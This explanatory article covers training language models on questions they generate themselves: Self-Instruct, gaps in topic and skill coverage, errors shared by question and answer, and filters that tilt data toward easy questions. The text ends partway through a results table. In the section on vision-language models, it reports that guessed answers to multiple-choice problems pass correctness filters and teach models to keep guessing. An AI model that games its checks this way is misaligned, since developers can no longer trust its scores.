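# Language models trained on their own generated questions, and why they often fail to improve on hard cases

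## How does a language model train on questions it wrote itself?

To improve a language model with self-generated questions, developers have the model write questions and answer them, then train it further on the pairs that pass some kind of check. They adopted this method because good training questions are slow and expensive for people to write, while a model can write tens of thousands for a few hundred dollars.

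"Question" here means any prompt used for training, such as a sum or a request to write an email or sort a list. Research papers also call it a query, an instruction or a task. The question writer is the copy of the model that produces the questions, and the solver is the copy that answers them and learns from the result. Often a single network does both.

### How training changes a model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives more probability to whatever word or word fragment comes next. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then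 ran on through the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, produced two sentences about Bush and stopped.

Fine-tuning on examples, one kind of further training, keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Each example contains a prompt and a good response, in a fixed format with a marker for the end of the response. Training makes the response more likely given the prompt. Developers usually exclude the prompt from the loss calculation, so a model fine-tuned on its own questions practises answering them but not asking better ones.

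Reinforcement learning from a correctness signal requires a way to check answers, but no example response to copy. The solver receives a question and samples several answers, which differ because the sampling is partly random. A verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, then scores each one. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating questions together with their verifiers, writes the reward for answer *a*ᵢ as *r*ᵢ = V(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the verifier V accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the solver's parameters to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Lambert illustrates this with the sum of all primes below 20, where a short piece of code extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For a programming question, the verifier can run the program against tests. A vote among the solver's own answers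 or a second language model can also act as a verifier, but either may accept a wrong answer.

Sampling also gives a measure of difficulty. The success rate of a question, written *p*, is the chance that one sampled answer from the solver is correct. If 4 of 16 sampled answers are right, *p* is about 0.25. A hard case is a question with *p* near zero. Difficulty therefore depends on the solver as much as on the question. A puzzle that any adult can do may be a hard case for a small model, and training can turn a hard case into an easy one. Lambert reports that many developers keep only questions that the starting model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time. If the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, the update has no contrast between right and wrong answers to use.

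### The stages of the loop

The question writer produces questions, usually from a prompt that contains a few examples or a source text, and the solver answers them. A filter discards question-answer pairs that look faulty or useless, and training on the rest produces a new version of the model. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reduces the core of this process to two steps: one model writes the questions, and another writes the answers that the next model learns from. The general term for training a model on its own output is self-training.

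Some systems then use the newly trained model to write the next round of questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), which deals with questions about images, writes this cycle as M*ₜ* → D*ₜ* → M*ₜ*₊₁, where model M*ₜ* produces dataset D*ₜ*, and training on that dataset yields model M*ₜ*₊₁. In each round, the newest model proposes the questions, but the original model, M₀, still rewrites and filters them.

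A filter can examine the question, the answer or both. A question is valid if it is well posed and meets its specification, however difficult it is. "What is the largest prime number?" is invalid because no such number exists. Any solver that names a number will be wrong, so the success rate is zero, the same as on a valid problem that is too hard for the solver. A developer therefore can't tell from a low success rate alone whether a question is hard or invalid.

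Even the first systems of this kind had to choose how to filter the model's answers. STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on its own written-out reasoning, kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct final answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other work that kept the most common answer across many samples, or had the model judge its own output. The more a check relies on the model, the more easily mistakes get through, because the same flaw can lead the model to produce a wrong answer and then approve it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

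### Self-Instruct, the founding example

*SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of this work. It used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

The researchers and their labmates began by writing 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. At every step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier by GPT-3. It put them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and left the ninth entry blank for GPT-3 to continue. A second prompt had GPT-3 identify which of the new instructions called for classification, meaning a choice from a small set of labels. A third had it write an input, where the task needed one, and then an output. For classification tasks, GPT-3 wrote the label first and then the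 input, because starting with the input tended to produce inputs that all fitted the same label.

Self-Instruct added a new instruction to its pool only if the instruction's ROUGE-L similarity to every one already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and identical texts score 1. "Sort the list in ascending order" and "Sort the list in descending order" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the pool could hold only one of them. This rule keeps the wording varied but doesn't take difficulty into account. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instructions of unusual length, outputs that repeated the input, and instances that gave different outputs for the same input. The pipeline never verified answers against known correct ones.

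The final pool contained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, and cost about $600. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the whole collection. The pool had grown in many small steps, but this was the only training run, so the system completed just one cycle of generating and training.

They tested the trained model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks, with 100 instances per task. None of these tasks had appeared in training, and they gave the model only the task's definition and the input. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to score the model's response against a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

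| Model | Instruction training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| T5-LM (11 billion parameters) | None | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 | Existing public dataset (T0's) | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Its own generated data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's human annotations and private user data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | The benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |

GPT-3 thus came within a point of InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had tuned with paid human labour. Much of the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 is better understood as learning to follow an instruction and stop than as a gain in ability. When Wang and colleagues read the untuned model's responses, they found mostly irrelevant, repetitive text that didn't end. The test allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and surplus words lower a response's ROUGE-L score, so a correct answer followed by a page of rambling scores badly. T5-LM,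 a far smaller model that also had no instruction training, scored 25.7, so 6.8 is a poor measure of what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. Most importantly, GPT-3 wrote the answers in the training data itself, and the untuned model could already do many such tasks when prompted with a few worked examples.

The gains on this benchmark levelled off after several hundred instructions, which also suggests that the model was mostly learning a format, since teaching new skills would take far more data. Lambert describes the same change in a classroom exercise with a one-billion-parameter base model. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps on human-written examples it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. Format may not account for all of the gains, though. Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 new instructions modelled on everyday uses, such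 as email and programming, and graded the responses by hand. On these instructions, the tuned model trailed InstructGPT-001 by 5 percentage points, and its performance kept improving until the training set reached about 16,000 instructions.

An audit of the data fits this reading. One of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each, and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited their instruction. Only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples were sound in every field. The model still improved a great deal, even though nearly half the training examples were flawed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to most of the faulty examples being in the right format or partly correct. Such examples are enough to teach a model the format of an answer, but answers that are wrong four times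 in ten would be much less effective for teaching a skill the model lacks.

Language models do best on the kinds of text that occur often in their pretraining data. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote that they would not be surprised if most of Self-Instruct's gains fell on tasks common in that data, and if models trained with it were brittle on uncommon or creative instructions. They did not measure this. They also expected the method to work best with large models and worried that it would amplify social biases.

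Self-Instruct's 2022 results are dated. They came from GPT-3, a base model of a kind that few people now use directly, and a developer only has to teach a model to follow instructions once. Datasets have also grown. Lambert's *Lecture 7* compares Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, with OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. A model that already answers questions fluently has to gain something other than instruction-following from its own data, and the 2022 results cannot show whether it does.

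### Who writes the questions, and who writes the answers

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote both the questions and the answers, except for the seed examples. Other systems get the questions, the answers, or both from another source, so their results need separate treatment.

In the most cautious arrangement, the questions are fixed in advance, usually by people, and the model writes only the answers. STaR worked this way and checked the model's answers against known ones. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) used no known answers. It took 53,125 mathematics questions from an existing collection, with smaller sets for science and coding, and discarded the solutions that came with them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, wrote up to eight solutions per question. The same model then judged each solution in three stages, up to five times per stage, and a single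 rejection excluded it. At the strictest setting, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 on the HMMT, two mathematics competitions for school students. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding. With fixed questions, a model cannot steer the training towards topics it favours, although a question drops out if none of its solutions passes.

When the model also writes the questions, nothing outside it controls the subject matter, but an outside source can still supply the answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. The Lua interpreter then ran each program, and the true output became the training target. A program joined the training set if at least one of four predictions was wrong. This method yields a correct example even from a program whose output the model never predicts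 correctly, which the model's own answers could not provide. On a fresh exam of 2,340 items, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 16.7% after three rounds, though a single round on the same amount of data reached 14.6%.

In the remaining arrangement, a stronger model writes the questions, the answers or both. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Lambert distinguishes this everyday usage from a narrower technical one, in which the weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. *Ask to Distill* (2026) uses a mixed form in which the training questions are synthetic, the student writes its own reasoning, and the teacher's probabilities along that reasoning guide the student's training.

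The literature often blurs the distinction between self-improvement and distillation. *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* correctly classifies Self-Instruct as self-improvement and Alpaca, which borrowed its recipe, as distillation. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes Self-Instruct as tuning smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary one, which is Alpaca's design. Such mistakes are easy to make because the terms are used inconsistently. Lee and Liang call their method distillation although it uses no stronger model, while *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows teacher models in its definition of self-improvement, provided the process runs without continuous human help.

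*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) argues that if a stronger model is used anywhere in the chain, nobody can tell whether the loop itself produced the gain. Self-Instruct includes a small example of a stronger model's effect. Wang and colleagues kept their generated instructions and inputs, had the stronger InstructGPT-003 rewrite the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. On the hand-graded instructions, the new version did 10% better than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers.

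## What does a model leave out when it writes the questions?

A model that writes its own training questions determines what it practises. If it writes exercises in school mathematics, for example, they might include almost nothing on probability. They might cover every topic but require only calculations, so the model never practises finding the mistake in someone else's working. The model might also have learned a false rule and apply it both when writing a question and when answering it. The question and answer would then agree, so a check for agreement would not catch the error.

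A model that writes its own training questions can have two kinds of blind spot. It rarely writes questions on some topics or skills, so training does little to improve the model there. It also gets some kinds of question consistently wrong with no visible sign of a mistake, which can do more harm because training reinforces the error.

### The coverage argument

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the question writer produces question *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be how often *x* comes up in the developer's intended use (the target distribution). The loss, ℓ(*x*), measures how badly the solver does on *x*. The developer wants a low average loss over the target distribution, Σ *t*(*x*) ℓ(*x*), but training on self-written questions lowers Σ *q*(*x*) ℓ(*x*). Each question's influence on the model's parameters is weighted by *q*(*x*), so a question the writer almost never produces has almost no effect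 on training, even if it comes up often in use.

Suppose a certain type of question makes up one in 100 user requests but only one in 100,000 of the questions the model writes. A set of 52,445 questions, the size of Self-Instruct's, would contain about half an example of that type on average and would have a 59% chance of containing none. Statisticians often correct a mismatch between *q* and *t* by giving rare examples more weight, but that requires at least one example. Filtering can widen the mismatch. If a question passes the filter with probability *a*(*x*), the solver trains on questions in proportion to *q*(*x*)*a*(*x*), so even a type of question that the model often writes can disappear.

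A model gets no direct training signal from questions it never writes, but it can still improve on them by generalising from the ones it does write. The model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one changes its answers to others. Self-Instruct, for example, improved GPT-3 on tasks absent from its training data. Some methods rely on this by having the model write easier questions as steps toward a hard one.

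### Which topics and passages the questions reach

Wang and colleagues found a small case of this while building Self-Instruct. When GPT-3 had to write inputs for a task on detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. A solver trained on those could do well by always answering that there was no error. To correct this, they had the model write the label first, which forces some ungrammatical sentences into the data. They did this for the 22% of instructions that called for classification, but still listed unbalanced labels among the method's weaknesses.

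The repair works because a classification task has a short list of labels. Topics rarely come with such a list, so gaps are hard to measure and to fill. *Self-Study Reconsidered* gets around this by having models write questions about documents, where the text itself serves as the list. Two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, wrote about 4,000 questions on a single machine-learning paper and about 65,000 on each of two larger collections, the medical records of ten patients and a set of 16 research papers. Five kinds of prompt asked for a factual question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or a creative discussion. The larger model then marked the exact passages each question was based on.

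The models wrote questions about 16 papers, which contain about 98,000 tokens in total. They wrote roughly two questions for every three tokens, yet the questions eventually drew on only 78.4% to 81.6% of the text. Some of the rest may be text that nobody needs to ask about, but coverage rose quickly and then levelled off as later questions kept returning to the same passages. The larger model sometimes covered more of the text, but its coverage levelled off too.

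Different prompts also led to the same passages. The researchers measured the overlap between two prompts as the text both used divided by the text either used. This overlap averaged 0.39 to 0.46 on the two longer collections and 0.55 to 0.68 on the single paper. For comparison, if five prompts chose text independently and together reached 80% of it, each would cover about 28%, and any two would overlap by about 0.16.

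The presentation of a passage, as well as its content, affects how many questions a model writes about it. When the researchers put the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above an unremarkable paragraph, the share of questions based on that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. They also scattered copies of a block of web-page code through each document to imitate poorly cleaned scraped text. Averaged across six models from three families, the share of questions about this block was 85.3% for the single paper, 52.6% for the medical records and 61.8% for the 16 papers. The block combined tags, invented identifiers and dense numbers, all of which attract questions, so it is close to a worst case.

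Asking the model for four different questions at once reduced these averages to 75.4%, 32.1% and 42.8%. Assigning it a particular sentence to ask about reduced them much further, to 52.9%, 17.4% and 17.5%. As with writing the label first, the model no longer chooses the subject. But questions about single sentences tend to miss connections between distant parts of a document.

In another test, Qwen3-32B wrote 5,000 questions with each kind of prompt about a 600-cell table, which has no prose to draw the model's attention.

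| Kind of prompt | Cells reached (of 600) | Questions with no basis in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 504 | 0.5% |
| Summary | 385 | 47.8% |
| Restructuring | 187 | 62.9% |
| Practical use | 19 | 56.4% |
| Creative discussion | 0 | 90.4% |

The 5,000 factual questions missed 96 cells. If they had fallen on cells at random, they would have missed fewer than one on average. Rotating through the other prompts would have added many invented questions, so on this kind of material a greater variety of prompts makes the data worse. The researchers did not train models on the data to measure how much the omissions reduce accuracy.

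Models also differ in what they leave out. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) compared several models' competency questions, which specify what an ontology (a formal map of a subject's concepts) should be able to answer. GPT's questions clustered around a few core topics, and according to the paper, any single model may miss part of the full range of questions.

### Which skills the questions exercise

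A set of questions can cover every topic and still require only one kind of work. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write practice problems for 20 units of an American school mathematics curriculum, then compared them with 1,477 problems from the curriculum itself. The models ranged from the small Qwen-2.5-7B to GPT-5.2. The prompt described the unit, so the models did not have to choose a topic. A language model then sorted the problems by the kind of work they required, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time in a sample.

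The curriculum's human-written problems already leaned towards computation, with 49% asking for a computed value, but among the models' problems the share was 81%. Another 15% of the models' problems asked the pupil to construct something, such as a dot plot. Problems that ask the pupil to explain a mistake in someone's reasoning, or to match equations to graphs, each made up less than 1% of what the models wrote. R-Zero, which repeats the self-training loop for several rounds, also ends up repeating the same types of task.

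Tan, Nam and colleagues then tried two prompts designed to increase variety. One asked for 20 possible problems with an estimated probability for each, and the other for 20 problems reflecting diverse instructional values. The share of computation problems fell from 81% to 64%, but the share about analysing reasoning or connecting representations hardly changed. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, replacing names and numbers with placeholders removed 25% to 51% of the measured gain in varied wording, which suggests that much of the new variety was superficial. Computing and constructing still made up 96% of the output of two small open models further trained on the human-written problems.

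None of these prompts named the missing kinds of problem, so the models may well be able to write them on request. A developer can ask for error-spotting problems, but first has to notice that they are missing.

### When the question and the answer share an error

A question can also be invalid, or its answer wrong, and either fault can occur without the other. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving 16 models an answer and asking for a question with that as its only correct answer. It compared this task with ordinary question answering on 3,443 question-answer pairs, divided into three-digit numbers, numbers attached to facts (such as dates), well-known facts and obscure facts.

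Asked to write a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" The correct sum is 77, which GPT-4 gave when asked its own question. All the models tested were much worse at writing questions for numbers than at answering questions about them. For three-digit numbers, the gap in accuracy exceeded 80 percentage points for some models. With factual answers, however, models did slightly better at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better with numbers, but the result shows that a model that can solve a kind of problem cannot necessarily write one with a given answer.

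Claude Opus correctly answered 33% of its own invalid questions, so many of the faults did not come from ignorance. A training loop can recover something useful from such questions if the solver answers them without seeing the intended answer. The question about prime numbers, for example, is sound once 77 replaces 488 as its answer. If the loop instead discards every question on which the two answers disagree, it loses multi-step questions in particular. Among the strong models that Balepur and colleagues examined by hand, the invalid questions often required several steps, while the valid ones mostly required a single calculation or a fact.

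*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) describes a gap in the other direction. It proposes that models learn to produce expert-looking text without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, comparing how well each could write a response with how well it could pick the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but did worse than them at picking. The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. In one summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose the correct summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were carefully misleading.

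In a second test, the models often made mistakes when answering questions about text they had written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing, so this part of the comparison with humans is weaker. The result still matters for self-training, because a model that writes a good question may be unable to judge the answers to it.

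The stronger ability varies by task across the two papers. Balepur and colleagues found that for numbers, models were better at solving questions than writing them, while for facts they were slightly worse at solving. West and colleagues found that models were better at writing than judging on most of their tasks. A developer therefore has to test the question writer and the verifier separately in each domain, even when they are the same network.

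Comparing two answers exposes an error when they differ. In 91% of the cases that Balepur and colleagues analysed, either everything was correct or the mismatch revealed a fault. But the researchers chose the target answers. In a self-training loop, the model often supplies both the question and the answer, so a false belief can affect both.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A vote among a model's own answers would therefore accept a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

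A detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to inevitable because the samples agree by definition. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better on these errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, but not as well as it did on inconsistent ones. A different model is more likely to notice the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

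### Do the usual repairs widen coverage?

Developers usually try to broaden the range of questions a model writes by changing its prompt. They may add a seed document, ask the model to write as a particular kind of person, or give it an existing question to make harder. Seed documents bring in outside topics, but the model still draws more questions from some passages than from others.

A persona is a short description such as "a PR manager", and developers can easily generate millions of them. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based prompts with two sets written by people. One measure of variety was how much a compression program shrank each set, since repetitive text shrinks more. The human sets shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58 and the persona sets by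 2.84 and 3.20. The persona sets were also less varied on the other four measures. In a separate creative writing test, personas made larger models' responses more varied, but adding detail to the persona made no noticeable difference. These measures mostly concern wording, so they cannot show whether personas bring in new subjects.

Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, started with real searches from a British car-sales site, stored as lists of filters such as make and maximum price. Six recent models turned these searches into 118,098 queries in ordinary English. The researchers used nine kinds of prompt with the same searches, so the prompts could change only how a query expressed a search, not its subject. They then trained a separate small model on each prompt's queries to recover the filters, and tested each model on 1,214 queries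 written by people.

With a plain prompt, the small model scored 75.98 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented filters. Adding personality traits to the prompt raised the score to 77.99, though the variety of word pairs barely changed. Instructions about sentence form increased the variety of wording far more, but on their own raised the score only to 76.91. Some of the variety came from mistakes. Among 927 queries that every trained model had misread, a panel of language models judged 37% unfaithful to the original search, most often because the query had dropped a condition. Personas helped modestly on this task, where the difficulty lies in varied phrasing. The experiment could not show whether they also lead to new topics, because the searches had already fixed what each query was about.

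Evol-Instruct, the method of *WizardLM* (2023), targets difficulty more directly. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, using one of six prompts chosen at random each time. Five prompts make an instruction more complex by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps or complicating the input. The sixth is meant to produce a new, rarer instruction in the "same domain" as the old one. The method therefore has no step that deliberately goes beyond the domains in the starting set.

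Evol-Instruct's filter can also remove the questions the method was meant to create. It rejects a rewritten question if ChatGPT's response contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which *WizardLM* treats as a sign that the model has difficulty answering. In the notation above, *a*(*x*) falls when ChatGPT briefly apologizes for being unable to answer, but not when it gives a confident wrong answer.

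The evidence on whether such rewriting makes questions harder is mixed. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating physics problems from verified examples. Two solvers got 62.0% and 70.3% of the Evol-Instruct problems right, against 92.0% and 93.2% of those produced by showing the model a few examples. But the Evol-Instruct problems stayed closer to the originals, so they became harder without covering new material. A low success rate can also come from invalid problems, and *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions evolved by a model still include unreasonable constraints and nonsensical requests. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated Evol-Instruct's versions of coding tasks harder than the originals on average, but not consistently so.

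*HARDEN* (2026), a method for building harder test cases, shows that a rewritten question can look harder than it is. When a model tried to make a medical question harder in a single pass, it replaced "15 degrees head-down tilt" with a longer description of the same position but did not change the evidence that decided the answer. Letting the model search the web made the cases more realistic, adding details such as legal boilerplate or the row labels of a financial filing, but the decisive facts were just as easy to find. The cases became harder when the method selected rewrites based on how a model performed on them.

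Rewriting can do more than pad a question when the question writer has better tools. In *Code2Math* (2026), an agent that can write and run code explores a mathematics problem and develops a new one from it. Most of the solvers tested did worse on the new problems than on the originals. They also wrote much longer chains of reasoning and ran out of time more often, which the paper attributes to a deeper search for the solution, not just longer wording or heavier arithmetic.

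## Why do easy questions come to dominate the training data?

Most self-training loops keep only the answers that pass a check. This filter alone tilts the data towards easy questions, even when people write the questions and cover every topic. The solver is right more often on easy questions, so more of its answers to them are kept. In the notation of the coverage argument, a filter that accepts only correct answers makes *a*(*x*) equal to the success rate *p*, so the solver trains on each question in proportion to how often it already answers it correctly.

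### The arithmetic of keeping correct answers

Suppose the solver answers a question *k* times, with probability *p* of being correct each time. It gives *kp* correct answers on average. The chance that all *k* answers are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table applies both formulas to a pool of 100 questions with eight samples each.

| Questions | Success rate | Correct answers | Share of training data | Questions with at least one correct answer |
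|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.9 | 360 | 77.6% | 50 |
| 30 medium | 0.4 | 96 | 20.7% | 29.5 |
| 20 hard | 0.05 | 8 | 1.7% | 6.7 |

Hard questions make up 20% of the pool but under 2% of the training data, and about two thirds of them don't appear in it at all. With 64 samples per question, 96% of the hard questions get at least one correct answer and so are included, but the easy questions also get eight times as many correct answers as before, so hard questions still make up 1.7% of the training data.

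Harder questions need more samples to produce a correct answer. If *p* is the chance that a single sample is correct, a 90% chance of at least one correct answer takes 45 samples at *p* = 0.05 and about 2,300 at *p* = 0.001.

When the model also writes the questions, its tendency to write easy ones multiplies the effect of its tendency to answer easy ones correctly. If it wrote 65 easy, 30 medium and 5 hard questions, the hard ones would supply 2 of 566 correct answers, or 0.4%. If the loop checks answers by a vote, some of the few hard examples left may also train the model on wrong answers.

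### The skew in questions that people wrote

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in MetaMathQA, a popular set of synthetic mathematics data. MetaMathQA's developers built the part examined by having GPT-3.5 answer the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and keeping the answers that matched the known ones. People had sorted the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level was the largest. Yet 51.1% of the questions at that level ended up with no correct answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the answers in the data.

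The skew is milder on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The formulas predict this, because a model that gets nearly every question right has few answers to discard.

### Tail narrowing

In a loop with several rounds, each round's data comes from a model that has already trained on skewed data. Ding, Xi and colleagues studied this process on GSM8K with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024). In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on solutions written by people. In every later round, the newest model answered each of the same training questions *k* times, and they fine-tuned the original model on the correct answers.

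With only one or two samples per question, three of the four models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B) ended up worse than after the first round. More samples brought gains, but progress stopped after about the third round.

Ding and colleagues attribute the plateau to tail narrowing, the shrinking share of rare or difficult examples in self-generated data. They illustrate it with a bell curve whose variance is multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, in each round of biased sampling, so that *t* rounds leave λ^*t* of the original variance. With λ = 0.8, five rounds would cut the share of examples more than two original standard deviations from the average from about 4.6% to about 0.05%. The real loop is less extreme because it returns to the same fixed questions every round, and a lost question can reappear. Over many rounds, this kind of shrinkage is one cause of model collapse, in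 which models degrade by training on model output.

In one comparison, self-generated data contained fewer of the hardest MATH problems than human-written data. Its solutions were also shorter, most often around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The change in difficulty is the most direct evidence of tail narrowing, because easier questions need shorter solutions anyway, and a model's writing is usually more predictable to another model than a person's is, whatever the difficulty.

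To test whether the missing questions mattered, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution to the training data for every question that a model had failed on all *k* attempts. All four models were more accurate than with the ordinary loop, at every number of samples tried. Including the hard questions clearly helped, but the reference solutions also contained reasoning that the model had failed to produce. The gain could therefore have come from a better balance of easy and hard questions, from the new information, or from both.

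### Guided Self-Improvement

Reference solutions exist only if someone has written them, and repeated sampling is slow. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed Guided Self-Improvement, in which the model still writes the solution to a hard question but gets help. After eight ordinary samples, the method picks out the questions that the model answered correctly less than half the time. It then samples up to eight more answers to each, with one of these kinds of help:

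- Answer-driven guidance puts the known final answer in the prompt, and the model has to write reasoning that leads to it.
- Rationale-driven guidance shows the model the complete reference solution.
- Interactive sampling lets the model fail first. Llama3-70B, a much larger model, then compares the failed attempt with the reference solution and writes feedback for a second try.
- State reset supplies the opening steps of the reference solution and adds more after each failure, until the model can finish the problem.

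The table gives the results for Llama3-8B after four rounds. Accuracy is the average over three test sets: AQuA (algebra word problems), GSM8K and MATH.

| Method | Answers sampled | Training questions solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions only | None | n/a | 37.27% |
| Ordinary loop, 8 samples | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.87% |
| Up to 64 unguided samples on hard questions | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.16% |
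| Up to 128 unguided samples on hard questions | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.55% |
| Answer-driven | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.71% |
| Rationale-driven | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.14% |
| Interactive sampling | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.34% |
| State reset | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.64% |

Guidance did better than brute force with a quarter to a third of the samples. Among the guided variants, state reset solved the fewest training questions but produced the most accurate model. It also came first for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and second to interactive sampling for DeepSeek-Math-7B. State reset probably does well because it leaves more of the solution for the model to work out. Models that saw the complete solution tended to skip steps when they rewrote it, so a hard question could enter the data with reasoning that was of little use for learning.

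State reset improved accuracy mostly on easier problems. Compared with fine-tuning on reference solutions, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 7.1 points on AQuA and 5.2 on GSM8K, but by only 0.6 on MATH, the hardest of the three.

Every variant also depends on a known answer, a reference solution or a larger model that was given both. These come from outside the loop, and a model that writes its own questions usually has none of them, so it can't use the method directly.

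### The "Matthew effect" in models that read images

Some of the same researchers later found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of self-training on 7,183 problems, mostly geometry with diagrams. The Matthew effect is a term from sociology for the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer.

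In one study, researchers sorted problems into five levels of roughly equal size, according to how often Qwen2-VL-7B solved each one in 64 attempts. In the self-generated data, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the correct answers and the hardest 1.5%. Some skew was inevitable because the levels were based on the model's own failures.

The gap also widened from round to round. In a run with four samples per question, problems the model got right every time took up a growing share of the data, while those it got right only once took up a shrinking share. Part of this shift is progress, because problems move from the second group to the first as the model learns to solve them. The change in answer length is harder to explain as progress. In the first round, the model's correct answers to the hardest problems were its longest, but by the fifth they had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136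 tokens, and were its shortest. Some gave a conclusion with no reasoning. Many of the problems are multiple choice, so a guess can pass the filter, and training on lucky guesses encourages more guessing.

Models trained with 16 sampled answers per question scored 3.89 points higher than those trained with 4 after one round, but 0.39 points lower after five.

Guo and colleagues tested four ways to rebalance the data. Threshold clipping keeps at most four correct answers per question. Repeat-based padding copies correct answers until every solved question has *k*. Adaptive-weighted resampling draws one more answer for each wrong answer the model gave. Guided resampling restarts the model partway through its own successful solutions, so it needs at least one such solution but no reference solution. The table shows average accuracy on three test sets after the last round, with 8 or 16 samples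 per question.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 31.18% | 31.18% | 41.66% | 41.66% |
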